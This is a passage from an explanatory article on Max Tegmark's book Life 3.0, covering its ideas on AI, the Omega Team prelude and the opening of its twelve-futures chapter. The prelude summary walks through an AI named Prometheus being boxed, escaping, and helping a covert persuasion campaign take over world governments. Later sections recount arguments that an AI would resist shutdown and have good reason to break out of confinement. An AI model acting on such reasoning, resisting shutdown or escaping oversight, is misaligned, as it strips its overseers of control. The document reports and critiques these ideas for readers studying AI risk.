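# Max Tegmark's Life 3.0: its opening story, its twelve AI futures and the debate about them

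## The book, its author and the ideas it starts from

*Life 3.0: Being Human in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* is a popular science book about what could happen to humanity, and to life in general, if people build machines more intelligent than themselves. Its author, Max Tegmark, is a Swedish-American professor of physics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In August 2017, Alfred A. Knopf published the book in the United States and Allen Lane published it in Britain. Penguin published a paperback in 2018.

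Tegmark worked on cosmology and quantum information for about 25 years before he turned to artificial intelligence (AI) in the 2010s. In 2014 he co-founded the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, and he still leads it. In *Smarter than us*, an interview for the Observer newspaper, Anthony writes that Tegmark was once in tears outside the Science Museum in London. People had learned how muscles work and then built machines that outdid them, and he saw that the same might happen with brains.

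The book has eight chapters, and Tegmark (2017) puts a story at either end of them, the first invented and the second true.

| Part | Title | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Prelude | The Tale of the Omega Team | A short story in which a secret group uses an AI to take over the world |
| 1 | Welcome to the Most Important Conversation of Our Time | The stages of life, the disputes about AI and some common misconceptions |
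| 2 | Matter Turns Intelligent | How lumps of matter can remember, compute and learn |
| 3 | The Near Future | Bugs, laws, weapons and jobs in the coming decades |
| 4 | Intelligence Explosion? | How superhuman AI might arrive and who would control it; also cyborgs and uploads (human minds copied into computers) |
| 5 | Aftermath: The Next 10,000 Years | Twelve long-run futures |
| 6 | Our Cosmic Endowment | How far life could spread through space, and with what resources |
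| 7 | Goals | Where goals come from and how to give them to machines |
| 8 | Consciousness | What subjective experience is, and whether machines could have it |
| Epilogue | The Tale of the FLI Team | The institute's own history and conferences |

In Ask Biologist's *Life 3.0*, a podcast interview from Arizona State University, Tegmark says he wrote the Omega story before anything else and meant it for chapter 4. His editor suggested opening the book with it.

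### The three stages of life

The title comes from chapter 1, which sorts life into three stages and is excerpted in Scientific American's *Will AI Enable the Third Stage of Life on Earth?* Tegmark defines life as "a process that can retain its complexity and replicate". He keeps the definition broad because a narrower one, such as one that required cells, would rule out intelligent machines and perhaps extraterrestrials. In his view, life replicates information. A bacterium that copies its DNA creates no new atoms but arranges other atoms in the same pattern. So every living thing has hardware, the matter it consists of, and software, the information that governs its behaviour. The three stages differ in how much of each a living thing can redesign.

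Bacteria are Life 1.0 and can redesign neither their hardware nor their software. Many of them can sense sugar and swim towards it, and Tegmark describes a rule such a cell might follow: if the sugar reading is lower than it was a couple of seconds ago, reverse the flagella (the propellers it swims with) to change direction. Bacteria don't learn this rule but inherit it in their DNA, where it evolved through mutation and natural selection over many generations.

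Tegmark classes humans as Life 2.0. Evolution still supplies the body, but people acquire most of their software by learning after birth, and they choose more of it as they grow up. He calculates that the connections between a person's brain cells can store about 100 terabytes of information, 100,000 times as much as the roughly one gigabyte in human DNA. He concludes that no baby could be born speaking perfect English and ready for a college entrance exam. The figures show that genes cannot hold everything an adult knows, but they are weaker evidence that genes could not hold English alone, since a dictionary and a grammar fit easily into a gigabyte.

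Learning also makes adaptation much faster. Bacteria need many generations to evolve resistance to an antibiotic, while a girl who learns that she has a peanut allergy starts avoiding peanuts at once. Through speech and then writing, people could pass on what they knew, and that knowledge could survive after they died. According to Tegmark, this is how humans came to dominate the Earth even though their DNA has not changed dramatically in 50,000 years.

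Life 3.0 would design its hardware as well as its software. It does not exist yet, but Tegmark reports that many researchers think AI may bring it about during the coming century. He admits that the boundaries between stages are fuzzy. Mice learn a good deal but cannot pass much of it on, so they might count as Life 1.1, and humans with pacemakers and artificial knees might count as 2.1. The scale measures only self-design, so a being could reach the third stage without being conscious or kind. It would not have to be a machine, since a human who could rebuild body and brain at will would also qualify.

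### Intelligence and what it runs on

Tegmark defines intelligence equally broadly, as the ability to accomplish complex goals. He told Ask A Biologist that he dislikes "carbon chauvinism", the attitude that only things made of cells or carbon atoms can be smart. By his definition a chess program is intelligent, but only narrowly. Anthony points out that a program no human champion can beat at chess would be useless against a child at noughts and crosses. The book focuses on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do any intellectual task at least as well as a human, and superintelligence, which is general intelligence far above the human level.

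The word "goal" does not imply feelings or wishes. The Future of Life Institute's *The Top Myths About Advanced AI* gives the example of a heat-seeking missile, which has a goal in the sense that hitting a target is the simplest explanation of how it moves. Whether the missile experiences anything makes no difference to the person it is chasing.

Tegmark's argument that a machine can have general intelligence rests on the claim that computation is substrate-independent, meaning that it does not depend on the material it runs on. In *Substrate-Independence*, Tegmark (2017) explains the idea using waves. Physicists can calculate how sound fades with distance or bends through a doorway without knowing what air consists of. The only property of the air in the equation is the speed of the wave, and physicists were using that equation long before anyone had established that atoms exist.

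Computation works in the same way. The British mathematician Alan Turing proved that many kinds of machines are universal, meaning that each can perform any computation the others can. A conscious character inside a computer game therefore could not tell whether the game ran on a phone or a desktop. Chapter 2 of the book adds that any logic circuit can be built from one simple component, the NAND gate, which outputs 0 only when both of its inputs are 1. Computation always needs some substrate, but almost any will do if someone can arrange it into such parts. In a passage that Impett quotes in *Prometheus Wired*, Tegmark infers that intelligence comes down to processing information and does not need "flesh, blood or carbon atoms".

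If the brain's intelligence is a matter of computation, Turing's result removes one reason for thinking that AGI is impossible, but it does not show how to build AGI or when it will arrive. Tegmark goes further on consciousness. He takes it to be the way information feels when it is processed in certain complex ways, so experience too would be independent of its material. He presents this as an idea he likes and admits that nobody yet knows which kinds of processing would qualify, but his argument about danger does not depend on it.

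### The intelligence explosion

In 1965 the mathematician Irving John Good, a British codebreaker in the Second World War, made an argument on which much of the book depends. If a machine far surpassed every human at every intellectual activity, it could also design better machines than people can, since designing machines is one of those activities. Those machines could design still better ones, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first machine to surpass humans in this way would be the last invention they need ever make, so long as it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

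This looping process is now called recursive self-improvement. Good thought the intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but his premises imply only that improvement could continue, not how fast. Each step might be harder to find than the one before, or might have to wait for a factory to make new chips.

This leads to the dispute over takeoff speed, which is how quickly a machine passes from below human intelligence to far above it. A fast takeoff takes days and a slow one takes decades. The speed affects who ends up in charge. If one laboratory's system made the transition over a weekend, its rivals would have no time to respond, and the result could be unipolar, with one entity controlling the world, as at the end of the prelude. If the transition took thirty years, competitors could copy the system and catch up. That would make a multipolar outcome more likely, with several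 powers holding one another in check as nuclear-armed states do today.

Whoever builds such a machine might try to cut it off from the internet and the outside world, which is called confinement or boxing. Tegmark's example is a transcription program inside a sealed simulated computer. The box takes in one audio file, puts out one text document, and then erases its whole memory, so the program can't learn from one job to the next or copy itself anywhere.

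### Competence, not malice

Why would anyone want to box a machine that has no ill will? In an excerpt from chapter 7, Tegmark (2017), in *Friendly AI*, answers that the real risk "isn't malice but competence". People who flood an anthill to build a hydroelectric dam do not hate ants. They have a goal, they are good at achieving it, and the ants are in the way. A superintelligence with goals unlike ours could treat us in the same manner. (The interview by Anthony has Tegmark saying "incompetence", but his next sentence there, on how good such a machine would be at attaining its goals, makes sense only with the other word.)

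He adds that a superintelligence will by definition prevail over humans, because he defines intelligence as the ability to accomplish goals. This is too hasty, because winning a conflict also depends on what each side starts with and what it has access to. Confinement is an attempt to put the machine at a disadvantage in both.

Tegmark has a better argument for why a harmless-sounding goal could still lead to trouble, which he takes from the physicist Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His example is a robot in a computer game whose only goal is to save sheep from a wolf. The robot can't save any more sheep if a bomb destroys it, so it has a reason to protect itself. It also has a reason to explore, because it may find a shorter path to the pasture, and to pick up a potion that makes it faster and a gun to shoot the wolf. Nobody programmed the robot to protect itself or gather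 resources, but doing both helps it save sheep. Almost any goal would lead to the same behavior, so Tegmark expects a superintelligence to resist shutdown unless its designers take great care.

The remedy is goal alignment, making a machine's goals match those of the people it affects. Tegmark divides the problem into three parts, all unsolved when he wrote.

The machine must first learn our goals, and people leave most of what they want unsaid. A self-driving car that took literally a request to reach the airport as fast as possible would get its passenger there covered in vomit and chased by helicopters. In one approach, inverse reinforcement learning, the machine infers goals from behaviour. A single case is rarely enough, because an AI that sees a firefighter run into a burning house and carry out a baby might conclude either that she values the child's life above her own comfort or that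 she went in to get warm. The hope is that many observations would rule out the silly explanations.

The AI must then adopt those goals, which is difficult because of timing. At first the machine is too dumb to understand what we want, and later it may be powerful enough to stop us from changing its goals. Children spend years between these stages, at roughly their parents' level, but an AI might pass through in "days or hours". Some researchers are working on corrigibility, which means designing a system that does not mind when people switch it off and alter its goals.

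Finally, the machine must retain its goals. Omohundro's reasoning suggests that it would, since a machine that let its goals change would be less likely to achieve its current ones. Tegmark doubts this. He asks readers to imagine being a robot that ants have built to help with their anthills, and whether they would go on optimising anthills for ever after becoming as intelligent as a human. People already use birth control to get round the goals their genes gave them. The comparison is imperfect because evolution gave humans desires that usually led to children, rather than the explicit goal of having them, and a designer might do better. Tegmark concludes that nobody yet knows how to guarantee that a machine would keep its goals, or whether this is possible.

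### Three camps and a question for the reader

In Chapter 1, Tegmark sorts opinion about AI into three camps, based on when, if ever, people think machines will surpass humans and whether they think that would be a good thing.

Digital utopians expect superhuman AI and welcome it. Tegmark's leading example is Google co-founder Larry Page, whom he heard debate the matter with Elon Musk. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) quotes Tegmark's summary of Page's view. Page sees digital life as a "natural and desirable" stage in how the cosmos evolves, and thinks people should leave digital minds free.

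Techno-sceptics do not worry either, because they think AGI is so hard to build that it is centuries away. Tegmark puts the roboticist Rodney Brooks in this group, along with the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who likened fear of killer robots to fear of overpopulation on Mars.

Tegmark belongs to the beneficial-AI movement, as does Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a standard AI textbook. Its members think that AGI may well come within decades and that a good outcome is possible but not guaranteed, so they want safety research to begin early.

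The third camp disagrees with the sceptics less than it appears to. The Future of Life Institute notes that Ng cares about safety but puts near-term problems first because he expects AGI later. It also reports a poll of AI researchers at a 2015 conference in which the median guess for human-level AI was 2045, though some said hundreds of years or more. Tegmark replies to those who put the chance of AGI at 1% that people insure their houses against fires less likely than that. The third camp disagrees more deeply with the utopians, because they agree with Tegmark that superhuman AI can arrive but reject his view that it needs steering.

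Tegmark says he wrote the book to bring more people into this argument. "I don't tell people what they should think," he told Ariel Conn of FLI in a podcast interview that Davey (2017) posted as *Transcript*. He compares society to a student who comes for career advice and, when he asks where she wants to be in 20 years, can only list the diseases and accidents she might suffer. He says she needs to choose a destination before they discuss the pitfalls. He complains that nearly all films about the future are gloomy and that politicians promise to raise something by 5%. He does take a position on some things, and in the same interview he asks listeners to give money to AI safety research, including his own institute's. But he leaves the question of where humanity should end up to his readers, and he set up a website to collect their ideas. When Conn asked whether some directions were likelier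 than others, he gave no odds and talked about which problems to take on first, beginning with jobs and autonomous weapons.

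## The opening story: a secret team uses AI to take over the world

Tegmark tells this as a story, with a timeline and a budget, before he argues for any of it. *The Last Invention of Man*, an excerpt in Nautilus that prints nearly the whole prelude, begins inside a technology company that Tegmark never names. Most of its staff sell commercial uses of narrow AI. A small group, the Omega Team, works on the chief executive's dream of building AGI. Their colleagues see them as likeable dreamers who are always decades from their goal, and the Omegas encourage this view because they have almost reached it.

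The chief executive picked the team's members for their idealism as well as their ability. He has warned them that powerful governments would do almost anything, including kidnapping, to shut the project down or steal the code. They go ahead because they believe that if they don't do it first, someone less idealistic will. Tegmark says many physicists joined the Manhattan Project for the same reason.

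They call their AI Prometheus. On launch day it still lags far behind people in many areas, such as social skills, because the team has concentrated on making it good at programming AI systems. Following Good's argument, they are betting that if Prometheus can improve itself, it can pick up the other skills later.

Tegmark explains in a footnote that, for simplicity, he set the story in the economy and technology of his own day, although most researchers then guessed that human-level AI was at least decades away. He expected the Omegas' plan to become easier as people ordered more services online with no questions asked.

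### The first weekend

The Omegas start Prometheus at nine on a Friday morning, after telling their families they are on a company retreat. The machine fills a guarded, air-conditioned room. It has no internet connection, but it can learn from a stored copy of much of the web, including Wikipedia, the Library of Congress and a large part of Facebook.

At first Prometheus is slightly worse than its makers at programming AI, but it is much faster, doing the equivalent of thousands of years of one person's work while they drink a Red Bull. By 10 a.m. it has produced version 2.0 of itself, which is a little better but still below human level. Version 5.0 is running by 2 p.m. and far exceeds the team's benchmarks, and by nightfall they have version 10.0. The nine redesigns come at a fairly steady pace of roughly one an hour, so the acceleration that the Omegas notice must lie in how much each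 version improves on the last.

Chapter 4 explains how Prometheus can improve so quickly. The team had compensated for poor software with a huge amount of hardware, so Prometheus doubles its abilities many times by rewriting only its software, which takes minutes or hours, whereas new chips would have taken months or years. The data it needed was also available from the start, but earlier versions weren't clever enough to use it. Bostrom calls such spare capacity an overhang.

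That evening the team turns to Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a real website where people do small paid tasks such as transcribing recordings or classifying images. Version 10.0 of Prometheus can do about half of these kinds of task well enough. The Omegas keep Prometheus itself offline and have it write a small program for each kind of task. They run those programs on computers rented from Amazon's cloud service, using accounts they opened months earlier in the names of thousands of invented people.

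Each dollar the Omegas spend on cloud computing brings in a little over two, and customers pay after about eight hours. The Omegas reinvest the money immediately, so it doubles every eight hours. That is growth of about 9% an hour, or eightfold a day. Tegmark compares this with an ordinary investor who is pleased with 9% a year, at which money doubles in about eight years.

Tegmark doesn't give the team's starting sum, but his figures allow an estimate. By Sunday they are making $1 million a day. If the first tasks went online at 8 p.m. on Friday, Sunday's payments would arrive at 4 a.m., noon and 8 p.m., with profits of 8, 16 and 32 times the original stake, or 56 times in all. They would therefore have needed a stake of about $18,000. If that sum kept doubling every eight hours for a full week, it would become more than $37 billion.

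The team's money can't keep doubling, because MTurk has a limited number of tasks and the team thinks it can't earn more than about $1 million a day without attracting attention. The profits also depend on having no competition. Tegmark points out in chapter 4 that if rival companies had software that could do the same tasks, the price of each task would fall to almost nothing.

### Why films and not games

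The Omegas now need something bigger to invest in, and they first consider the stock market. In a passage that the magazine cut, Tegmark (2017) says that nearly all of them have turned down a well-paid job developing AI for hedge funds. They decide against the stock market partly because new rules on derivatives, introduced after a crash the year before, limit what they could do. They also reason that anyone with the world's first superintelligent AI does better to invest in their own companies than in other people's. They consider having Prometheus hack into firms for inside information. Although they were chosen for their idealism, they reject the idea because it might draw attention.

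Computer games look far more promising. The team expects Prometheus to design a hit in 24 hours with $1 million of computing. Their model is *Skyrim*, which took over $400 million in its first week in 2011, but they plan on only $250 million in sales. Turning $1 million into $250 million takes about eight doublings. With one day to make the game and seven to sell it, the money would double once a day, or grow by about 3% an hour. This is a third of the MTurk rate, but the games market is so much larger that they could keep going by developing more games every day. Their target is $10 billion, which would take forty such hits.

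The team's security specialist talks them out of it. Nobody knows how Prometheus' goals might change as it rewrites itself, so the Omegas have decided to keep it boxed. The MTurk programs can run inside the sealed simulated computer described earlier, nicknamed Pandora's Box, because their inputs and outputs are so simple. A game with elaborate graphics needs full access to the player's computer, so the team can't seal it in the same way. They would be releasing a complicated program they don't fully understand onto machines connected to the internet. They also worry that a curious player might take the code apart, discover Pandora's Box and investigate what is inside. For the same reasons, they decide against selling other software, giving up a market worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

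The Omegas need a product that is valuable, easy for people to understand, and purely digital, so that manufacturing doesn't slow it down. A film fits because they can watch it from beginning to end and be confident that it won't help Prometheus escape.

Prometheus has read a few million books since learning to read on Friday, but on Sunday morning it is still bad at making films. It has to watch a few hundred, at about a minute each, before it can predict how reviewers and audiences will respond. That night the team watches Prometheus's first film, an animated comedy in the style of Disney's *Frozen*, and some of them cry at the end. Making it has used up most of the day's $1 million. The team chose animation so that nobody would ask who the actors were.

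The following Friday they open a website. They don't trust Prometheus to buy advertisements or recruit staff, so they have spent the week doing both themselves. The site begins with three series of three episodes each. The first episode of a series is free and the others cost 49 cents each. Prometheus adds new episodes daily. Within a month there are dozens of series in all the major languages, with characters whose mouths and hands move like a native speaker's, and revenue reaches $10 million a day. The company overtakes Netflix after two months, and after three it earns more than $100 million a day. At full price, that would be about 200 million paid episodes a day.

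Growth has slowed a lot by this point. Revenue rises tenfold in two months, so it doubles about every 18 days, compared with every eight hours for the money in MTurk and every day for the planned games. Tegmark doesn't explain the difference, but people have to discover a series and find time to watch it, however cheaply Prometheus can make it.

This success leads outsiders to suspect that the company has strong AI, and the Omegas spend a small part of their revenue on misleading them. Their cover story is that the company buys its series from independent producers in poorer regions, in places such as Tiruchchirappalli in India and Yakutsk in Siberia, which few journalists will bother to visit. The company hires real screenwriters as decoys. Renting so much cloud computing would look suspicious, so it also builds its own data centres through shell companies and presents them to local people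 as green projects. Prometheus draws up the plans in full detail, and the people who run the data centres don't know what the computers are doing.

### Technology and news

Prometheus soon works out how to build much better computer hardware. The quickest way might be a factory of robots under its direct control, but the Omegas refuse to build one because they fear it would escape. Instead they hire scientists and engineers at several sites and give them research reports written by Prometheus, telling each group that colleagues elsewhere did the work. The reports let the engineers skip most of the trial and error that usually makes research take years, so their speed now depends on how fast they can understand the reports and build what they describe. Prometheus estimates how long each step will take people and starts with tools that are quick to make and useful for making other tools. Within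 two years the Omegas have the best computer hardware in the world, which they keep secret and use only to upgrade Prometheus.

The public sees a boom in inventions from apparently unconnected companies. A South Korean start-up launches a battery that stores twice as much energy as a laptop battery at half the weight. A German company sells wire that superconducts at room temperature, and a Californian one tests a drug against the most common cancers. Robots, none of them close to human intelligence, gradually replace most workers in manufacturing, transport, shops and farming. A team of lawyers conceals that the Omegas control all these firms. The firms spend much of their profit on community projects such as schools, housing and care for the elderly, and they often hire people who lost their jobs to the new technology. They also give generously to local politicians and make sure the politicians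 get credit for the projects.

Within a year of the launch, the Omegas add news channels to their media company. The channels are free, carry no advertising and deliberately lose money, which competitors cannot afford to do. They offer high salaries to attract excellent reporters, and they pay members of the public for stories. Many of these stories actually come from Prometheus, which monitors the internet in real time. Tegmark does not explain how a machine with no connection does this, though a feed that carried data in but not out would fit the rest of the plot. In a divided country, each political faction gets its own channel, apparently under separate ownership. Where governments censor the news, the channels at first comply, under the internal slogan "The truth, nothing but the truth, but maybe not the whole truth".

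After about two years, the Omegas have won the public's trust and turn to persuasion. Their channels have already toned down the hostility between countries and parties. Now their films and documentaries emphasize the danger of nuclear war, and scientists who favour disarmament get plenty of airtime to discuss studies the Omegas have indirectly funded. Prometheus also designs courses on almost any subject, fitted to what each student already knows, and teachers are delighted with them. It uses the same skill to make what Tegmark calls persuasion sequences, series of videos in which each one changes the viewer's mind a little and makes them want to watch the next. To calm a conflict between two countries, the Omegas release documentaries in both that give a more nuanced account of how it began. They also report on who profits from the conflict and add likeable characters from each country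 to the other's popular shows.

By now the team's precautions have a large gap. Prometheus can't run a factory or put a program online, but the Omegas treat it as an oracle and follow its advice, including on whom to bribe. They could check a film by watching it, but they have no similar way to check a plan for the world's economy.

### Seven slogans and a world government

Support grows for a political programme with seven slogans: democracy, tax cuts, cuts in government social services, cuts in military spending, free trade, open borders and socially responsible companies. The parties that adopt it present themselves as the centre, between a greedy right and a spendthrift left. The hidden aim is to weaken every existing centre of power.

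Tegmark says that the five slogans from tax cuts to open borders weaken states. Tax cuts reduce a government's revenue, service cuts reduce what citizens get from it, and military cuts reduce its ability to use force. Free trade and open borders give it less control over which goods and people enter, and they expose local businesses to competition from companies backed by Prometheus. Socially responsible companies then provide the schools and clinics that the state no longer pays for, so people hardly miss the state and are grateful to the companies instead. Democracy helps because an empire that owns the most trusted media can influence voters more easily than it can influence a dictator. The study-guide publisher SuperSummary notes the irony that the Omegas promote democracy while replacing governments with a power that nobody elected. Tegmark mentions no election fraud, but Prometheus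 has picked and groomed the winning candidates.

Some people lose badly. Military contractors lose their orders. The Omegas keep their companies off the stock market, so share prices fall, which hurts financiers and ordinary people with pensions. But the Omegas' opponents can't agree on what to demand. The right sees its slogans winning, while the left dislikes the cuts but admits that services have improved. Old industries are too busy competing for bailouts to unite.

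The Omegas also win elections because they can afford to be generous. Before Prometheus, the poorest half of the world's people earned only about 4% of the world's income, so gifts worth another 4% would double what they live on. If Omega companies took a fifth of the world's income, for example, the gifts would cost them a fifth of what they earned. Such gifts could win many votes, because a poor person's vote counts as much as a billionaire's. They would win fewer in rich countries, where few voters belong to the world's poorest half, so the Omegas would have to rely more on their media and community jobs there.

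A group of companies then founds the Humanitarian Alliance, officially to coordinate the community projects. The Alliance gives people work in its cause rather than just handing out cash, and many become more loyal to it than to their own governments. The movement for a universal basic income, a minimum the state would pay everyone out of taxes, collapses because the Omega companies in effect provide the same thing. As tax cuts shrink national budgets, the Alliance's budget grows far larger than all of them combined, and it gradually takes on the role of a world government. A few dictators refuse bribes and resist violently until carefully organised coups and uprisings bring them down.

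The prelude gives no date for the takeover, but Tegmark says in chapter 4 that it took many years. Prometheus needed only a weekend to become a superhuman designer of AI. Most of the time after that was needed for people to learn, build, watch and vote.

### The same machine in other hands

Chapter 4 returns to the prelude and changes its plot. Tegmark first asks readers to suppose that the chief executive shared the aims of Hitler or Stalin and kept them to himself until he had enough power. Even if his aims were good at the start, power might have corrupted him.

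Such a ruler could use Prometheus to build a perfect surveillance state. Governments that record people's messages can't read them all, but Prometheus could understand every one. It could combine them with camera footage, card payments and phone locations to work out what almost everyone was doing and thinking. Tegmark imagines a compulsory bracelet, justified as a defence against crime and medical emergencies, that reports on its wearer and can cause pain or death. He thinks such a state would be virtually impossible to overthrow, because an automated force would carry out atrocities that human police sometimes refuse to commit. A ruler who didn't care about elections could also skip the years of persuasion and have Prometheus invent weapons that his opponents did not understand.

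In another version, the Omegas lose Prometheus. Armed federal agents raid the company, arrest the team and seize the technology for the government, or the raiders pose as federal agents but work for a foreign state or a competitor. The Omegas started the project because they thought the world would be safer if idealists built such an AI first, but that is true only if the idealists can keep control of it.

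### Prometheus escapes

Tegmark also retells the story from Prometheus' point of view. He supposes that the Omegas have given it the goal of helping humanity flourish as fast as possible. He doesn't assume that it resents being locked up, though he allows that a machine might have such feelings.

Tegmark asks readers to imagine that a disease has killed everyone else over the age of five, and that a group of kindergarten children has locked them in a cell and asked for help. The adult knows how to grow food, but the children won't let her out to show them. She could write instructions, but first she would have to teach them to read. They won't bring her power tools either, because they can't tell which ones she might use to break out. Even if she cares about the children, she has a good reason to escape, because she could do more for them outside the cell.

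Prometheus is in the same position. The Omegas' money doubled every eight hours at first, but then they slowed everything down to stay in control. By escaping, Prometheus could solve people's problems sooner and give rivals less time to interfere. It would have no particular reason to be loyal to the Omegas because they chose its goal, any more than people feel bound to spread the genes that shaped their own goals.

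The argument assumes that the machine's goal doesn't include keeping people in charge. A machine that also had that aim would fail at part of its task by escaping, and researchers who work on corrigibility hope to build something like this.

Tegmark calls an escape by Prometheus "highly likely" in this story because even he and his readers can find several glaring flaws in the team's security. This is slightly weaker than the claim Impett attributes to him in a critical review, that Prometheus would be bound to escape sooner or later. Tegmark describes a few ways it might escape but thinks the best ones would be those no human could imagine or guard against. He also mentions a version in which the Omegas release Prometheus deliberately, confident that it shares their goals and always will.

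After its escape, Prometheus has no money, supercomputer or human helpers. It earns its first million within a day, then starts the games business the Omegas had been afraid to try. The business earns what they had predicted, $250 million in the first week and $10 billion before long. Prometheus hires spokespeople who don't realise that almost everyone they meet on video calls is a simulation. It also builds the intelligent robots the Omegas had refused to make, and hidden factories to produce more. The last sceptics change their minds only when robots start settling the solar system. The Omegas held back mostly out of caution, so a less careful team with the same machine could also have moved faster, but with a greater risk of losing control of it.

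### What Tegmark wants the story to do

Tegmark had already told a short version of the story in 2015. In Scientific American's *Max Tegmark on the Threat of a Robot Takeover*, he imagined that he or his company had developed the first superhuman AI. He would quickly become the richest man in the world by outsmarting the stock market and out-patenting everyone else, and would fill the web with articles persuading people of his greatness. This would give him huge power over humanity's future "without anyone voting for me", and he said there were people he would not want in that position. The Omegas are about as well-meaning as such owners could be, so a reader who is still uneasy at the end of the prelude must object to their power itself or to how they got it.

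He also wants readers to forget the *Terminator* films. In chapter 4 he calls a takeover by robots with guns a silly scenario and worries that it distracts people from the real risks. The Future of Life Institute's *Benefits & Risks of Artificial Intelligence* makes the same argument without the fiction. A superintelligence would need no body, only an internet connection, to outdo financial markets, researchers and political leaders or to develop weapons that people can't understand. Even if nobody could build a robot, a clever and rich enough machine could pay people to do its work or trick them into doing it. In the prelude, Prometheus doesn't even have an internet connection. People build its computers, sell its films and vote for its candidates, mostly because they like what they get in return. Neither the Omegas nor Prometheus wishes anyone harm.

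The story is at the fast and dramatic end of the range Tegmark considers, and he doesn't offer it as a forecast. Experts dispute whether events could move so quickly or leave one group in control. He writes that his scenarios mainly show that "we're pretty clueless" about what will happen. He thinks the extreme ones are among the most valuable to study, whether or not they are the most likely. Unless someone can show that they are extremely unlikely, he argues, people need to understand them in time to take precautions.

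The prelude ends with the Omegas in control of the world and a question about what they planned to do with it. In chapter 4 Tegmark says he doesn't know, and asks what sort of future readers would want to create if they were in charge. He raised the same problem with Conn in the interview that Davey posted. He said people disagree about which values a powerful machine should protect, and asked whether it should have the goals of Donald Trump, Hillary Clinton or ISIS. He thought the choice could not be left to "tech nerds like myself". Chapter 5 offers readers twelve possible futures to choose from.

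## The twelve futures described in the book

In chapter 5, Tegmark asks readers to write down their answers to seven questions before he describes any futures. Do they want superintelligence to exist? Should humans stay as they are, merge with machines, become uploads or be replaced? Should people or machines be in control? Should AIs be conscious? Should we try to create good experiences, reduce suffering or aim for neither? Should life spread into space? Would readers mind if their successors were content but pursued goals that seem banal to us? He suggests that readers revisit their answers at the end of the chapter. The Future of Life Institute asked the public many of the same questions in its *Superintelligence survey*.

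Tegmark chose the twelve futures to cover the main hopes and fears he had found in other people's writing. He admits that the list isn't complete and that many of the descriptions lack detail, and he doesn't rank the futures by likelihood. The friends and colleagues he showed them to disagreed completely about which was best. People who liked one of the futures usually found something in it that bothered them.

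### What decides the outcome

At the end of the chapter, Tegmark sorts the futures by what happens to superintelligence and to humans. In five of them, people live alongside superintelligence. Four depend on machines that choose to keep people around: the libertarian utopia, where property rights protect everyone; the benevolent dictator, which rules openly for people's good; the protector god, which helps them in secret; and the zookeeper, which keeps some of them as curiosities. In the fifth, the enslaved god, humans hold a superintelligence captive.

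In four other futures, something prevents people from building superintelligence. In the gatekeeper future it is a machine, and in 1984 it is a surveillance state. In reversion, humanity has forgotten the technology, and in the egalitarian utopia nobody has a reason to build it. Humans die out in the remaining three. Conquerors kill them in one, descendants gently replace them in another, and in self-destruction they wipe themselves out and nothing replaces them.

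The table below compares the futures under Tegmark's headings. The answers come from his descriptions, which often don't allow a plain yes or no.

| Future | Does superintelligence exist? | Do humans exist? | Are they in control? | Are they safe? | Are they happy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libertarian utopia | Yes, many | Yes | Only of their own property | No guarantee | Some are |
| Benevolent dictator | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, if they obey | Mostly, but many find life pointless |
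| Protector god | Yes, in hiding | Yes | Partly, and they feel they are | Mostly | Mostly |
| Zookeeper | Yes | Some | No | Yes | Less than they could be |
| Enslaved god | Yes, in captivity | Yes | Yes, or at least its holders are | Depends on the holders | Depends on the holders |
| Egalitarian utopia | Not yet | Yes | Yes | Yes, while it lasts | Mostly |
| Gatekeeper | Yes, one | Yes | Yes, except over AI | No guarantee | Up to them |
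| 1984 | No | Yes | A bureaucracy is | From AI, but not from the state | Most don't know what they are missing |
| Reversion | No | Yes, about 100 million | Yes | No | Unclear |
| Conquerors | Yes | No | – | – | – |
| Descendants | Yes | Not in the end | Unclear | Until they die out | Very, until they die out |
| Self-destruction | No | No | – | – | – |

### Libertarian utopia

In this future, Earth has three kinds of zone. Many superintelligent AIs own the machine zones. They compete and cooperate with each other, and are too powerful for anyone else to challenge. They have agreed on one rule, respect for private property, which protects every intelligent being, including humans. The machine zones look like drab factories and data centres from the outside, but the minds inside have amazing experiences in virtual worlds. A small share of humanity lives in human-only zones, where groups of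 people agreed early on never to sell land to non-humans. These zones ban enhanced people and any machine as intelligent as a human. Life there is similar to today's but richer, with little poverty and cures for most diseases.

In the mixed zones, humans live among robots, uploads and cyborgs (people who have added machinery to their bodies), as the futurists Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil imagined. Most minds there are software, which can keep backups and borrow a robot body when they want one. They can also copy themselves and merge, so the size of the population keeps changing. Tegmark pictures uploads of Moravec, Kurzweil and Larry Page flying together as winged robots.

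Land is the only thing humans own that the machines want to buy, so it is enormously expensive. Most landowners in the mixed zones have sold a little of it to the AIs in return for a permanent income for themselves and their descendants, and no longer need to work. People without land can't do this, and Tegmark expects that some people would end up in squalor or indentured servitude. He cites *Manna*, a 2003 novel by Marshall Brain in which AI makes most Americans unemployable. They spend the rest of their lives in dreary welfare housing run by robots, and birth control in the water supply keeps them from having children.

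This future is attractive for its variety. People can enhance themselves, upload or stay as they are, and a mind has the same rights whatever it runs on. But Tegmark doubts it would ever come about. He reports that most AI researchers think cyborgs and uploads are harder to build than a superhuman machine designed from scratch, just as a mechanical bird was harder to build than an aeroplane. If superhuman machines come first, people may never make cyborgs or uploads.

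He also doubts that it would last. Nothing obvious would stop the AIs from merging, or the cleverest one from taking over, and they wouldn't need people. Kurzweil expects AIs to respect humans for having created them. Tegmark replies that this assumes machines feel gratitude, which even humans don't show towards their own genes. AIs that did respect property could still persuade people to sell their land. For example, a parent in a human-only zone might want the right to sell land to save a sick child. People might also have fewer children, as in Japan and Germany, and die out within a few thousand years.

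Property rights do little to prevent cruelty either. Tegmark's worst example is a psychopath who legally tortures an uploaded copy of an enemy in a virtual world, inflicting more pain than any physical body could feel. This would be legal only if the copy counted as property, but Tegmark has already said that the rights belong to every intelligent being, so the upload should own itself. Much would depend on who decided which minds count as owners.

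### A dictator, a hidden god and a zookeeper

A single AI could prevent that kind of suffering by running everything itself, as in the benevolent dictator scenario. This future might follow the prelude if the Omegas worked out how to make Prometheus want humanity to flourish and then handed it control. In this scenario, the AI has ended poverty, disease and nearly all crime. Everyone wears the bracelet from chapter 4, or an implant that does the same job, so the AI can watch, sedate, punish or kill anybody at any moment. People know they live in a dictatorship, and most approve of it.

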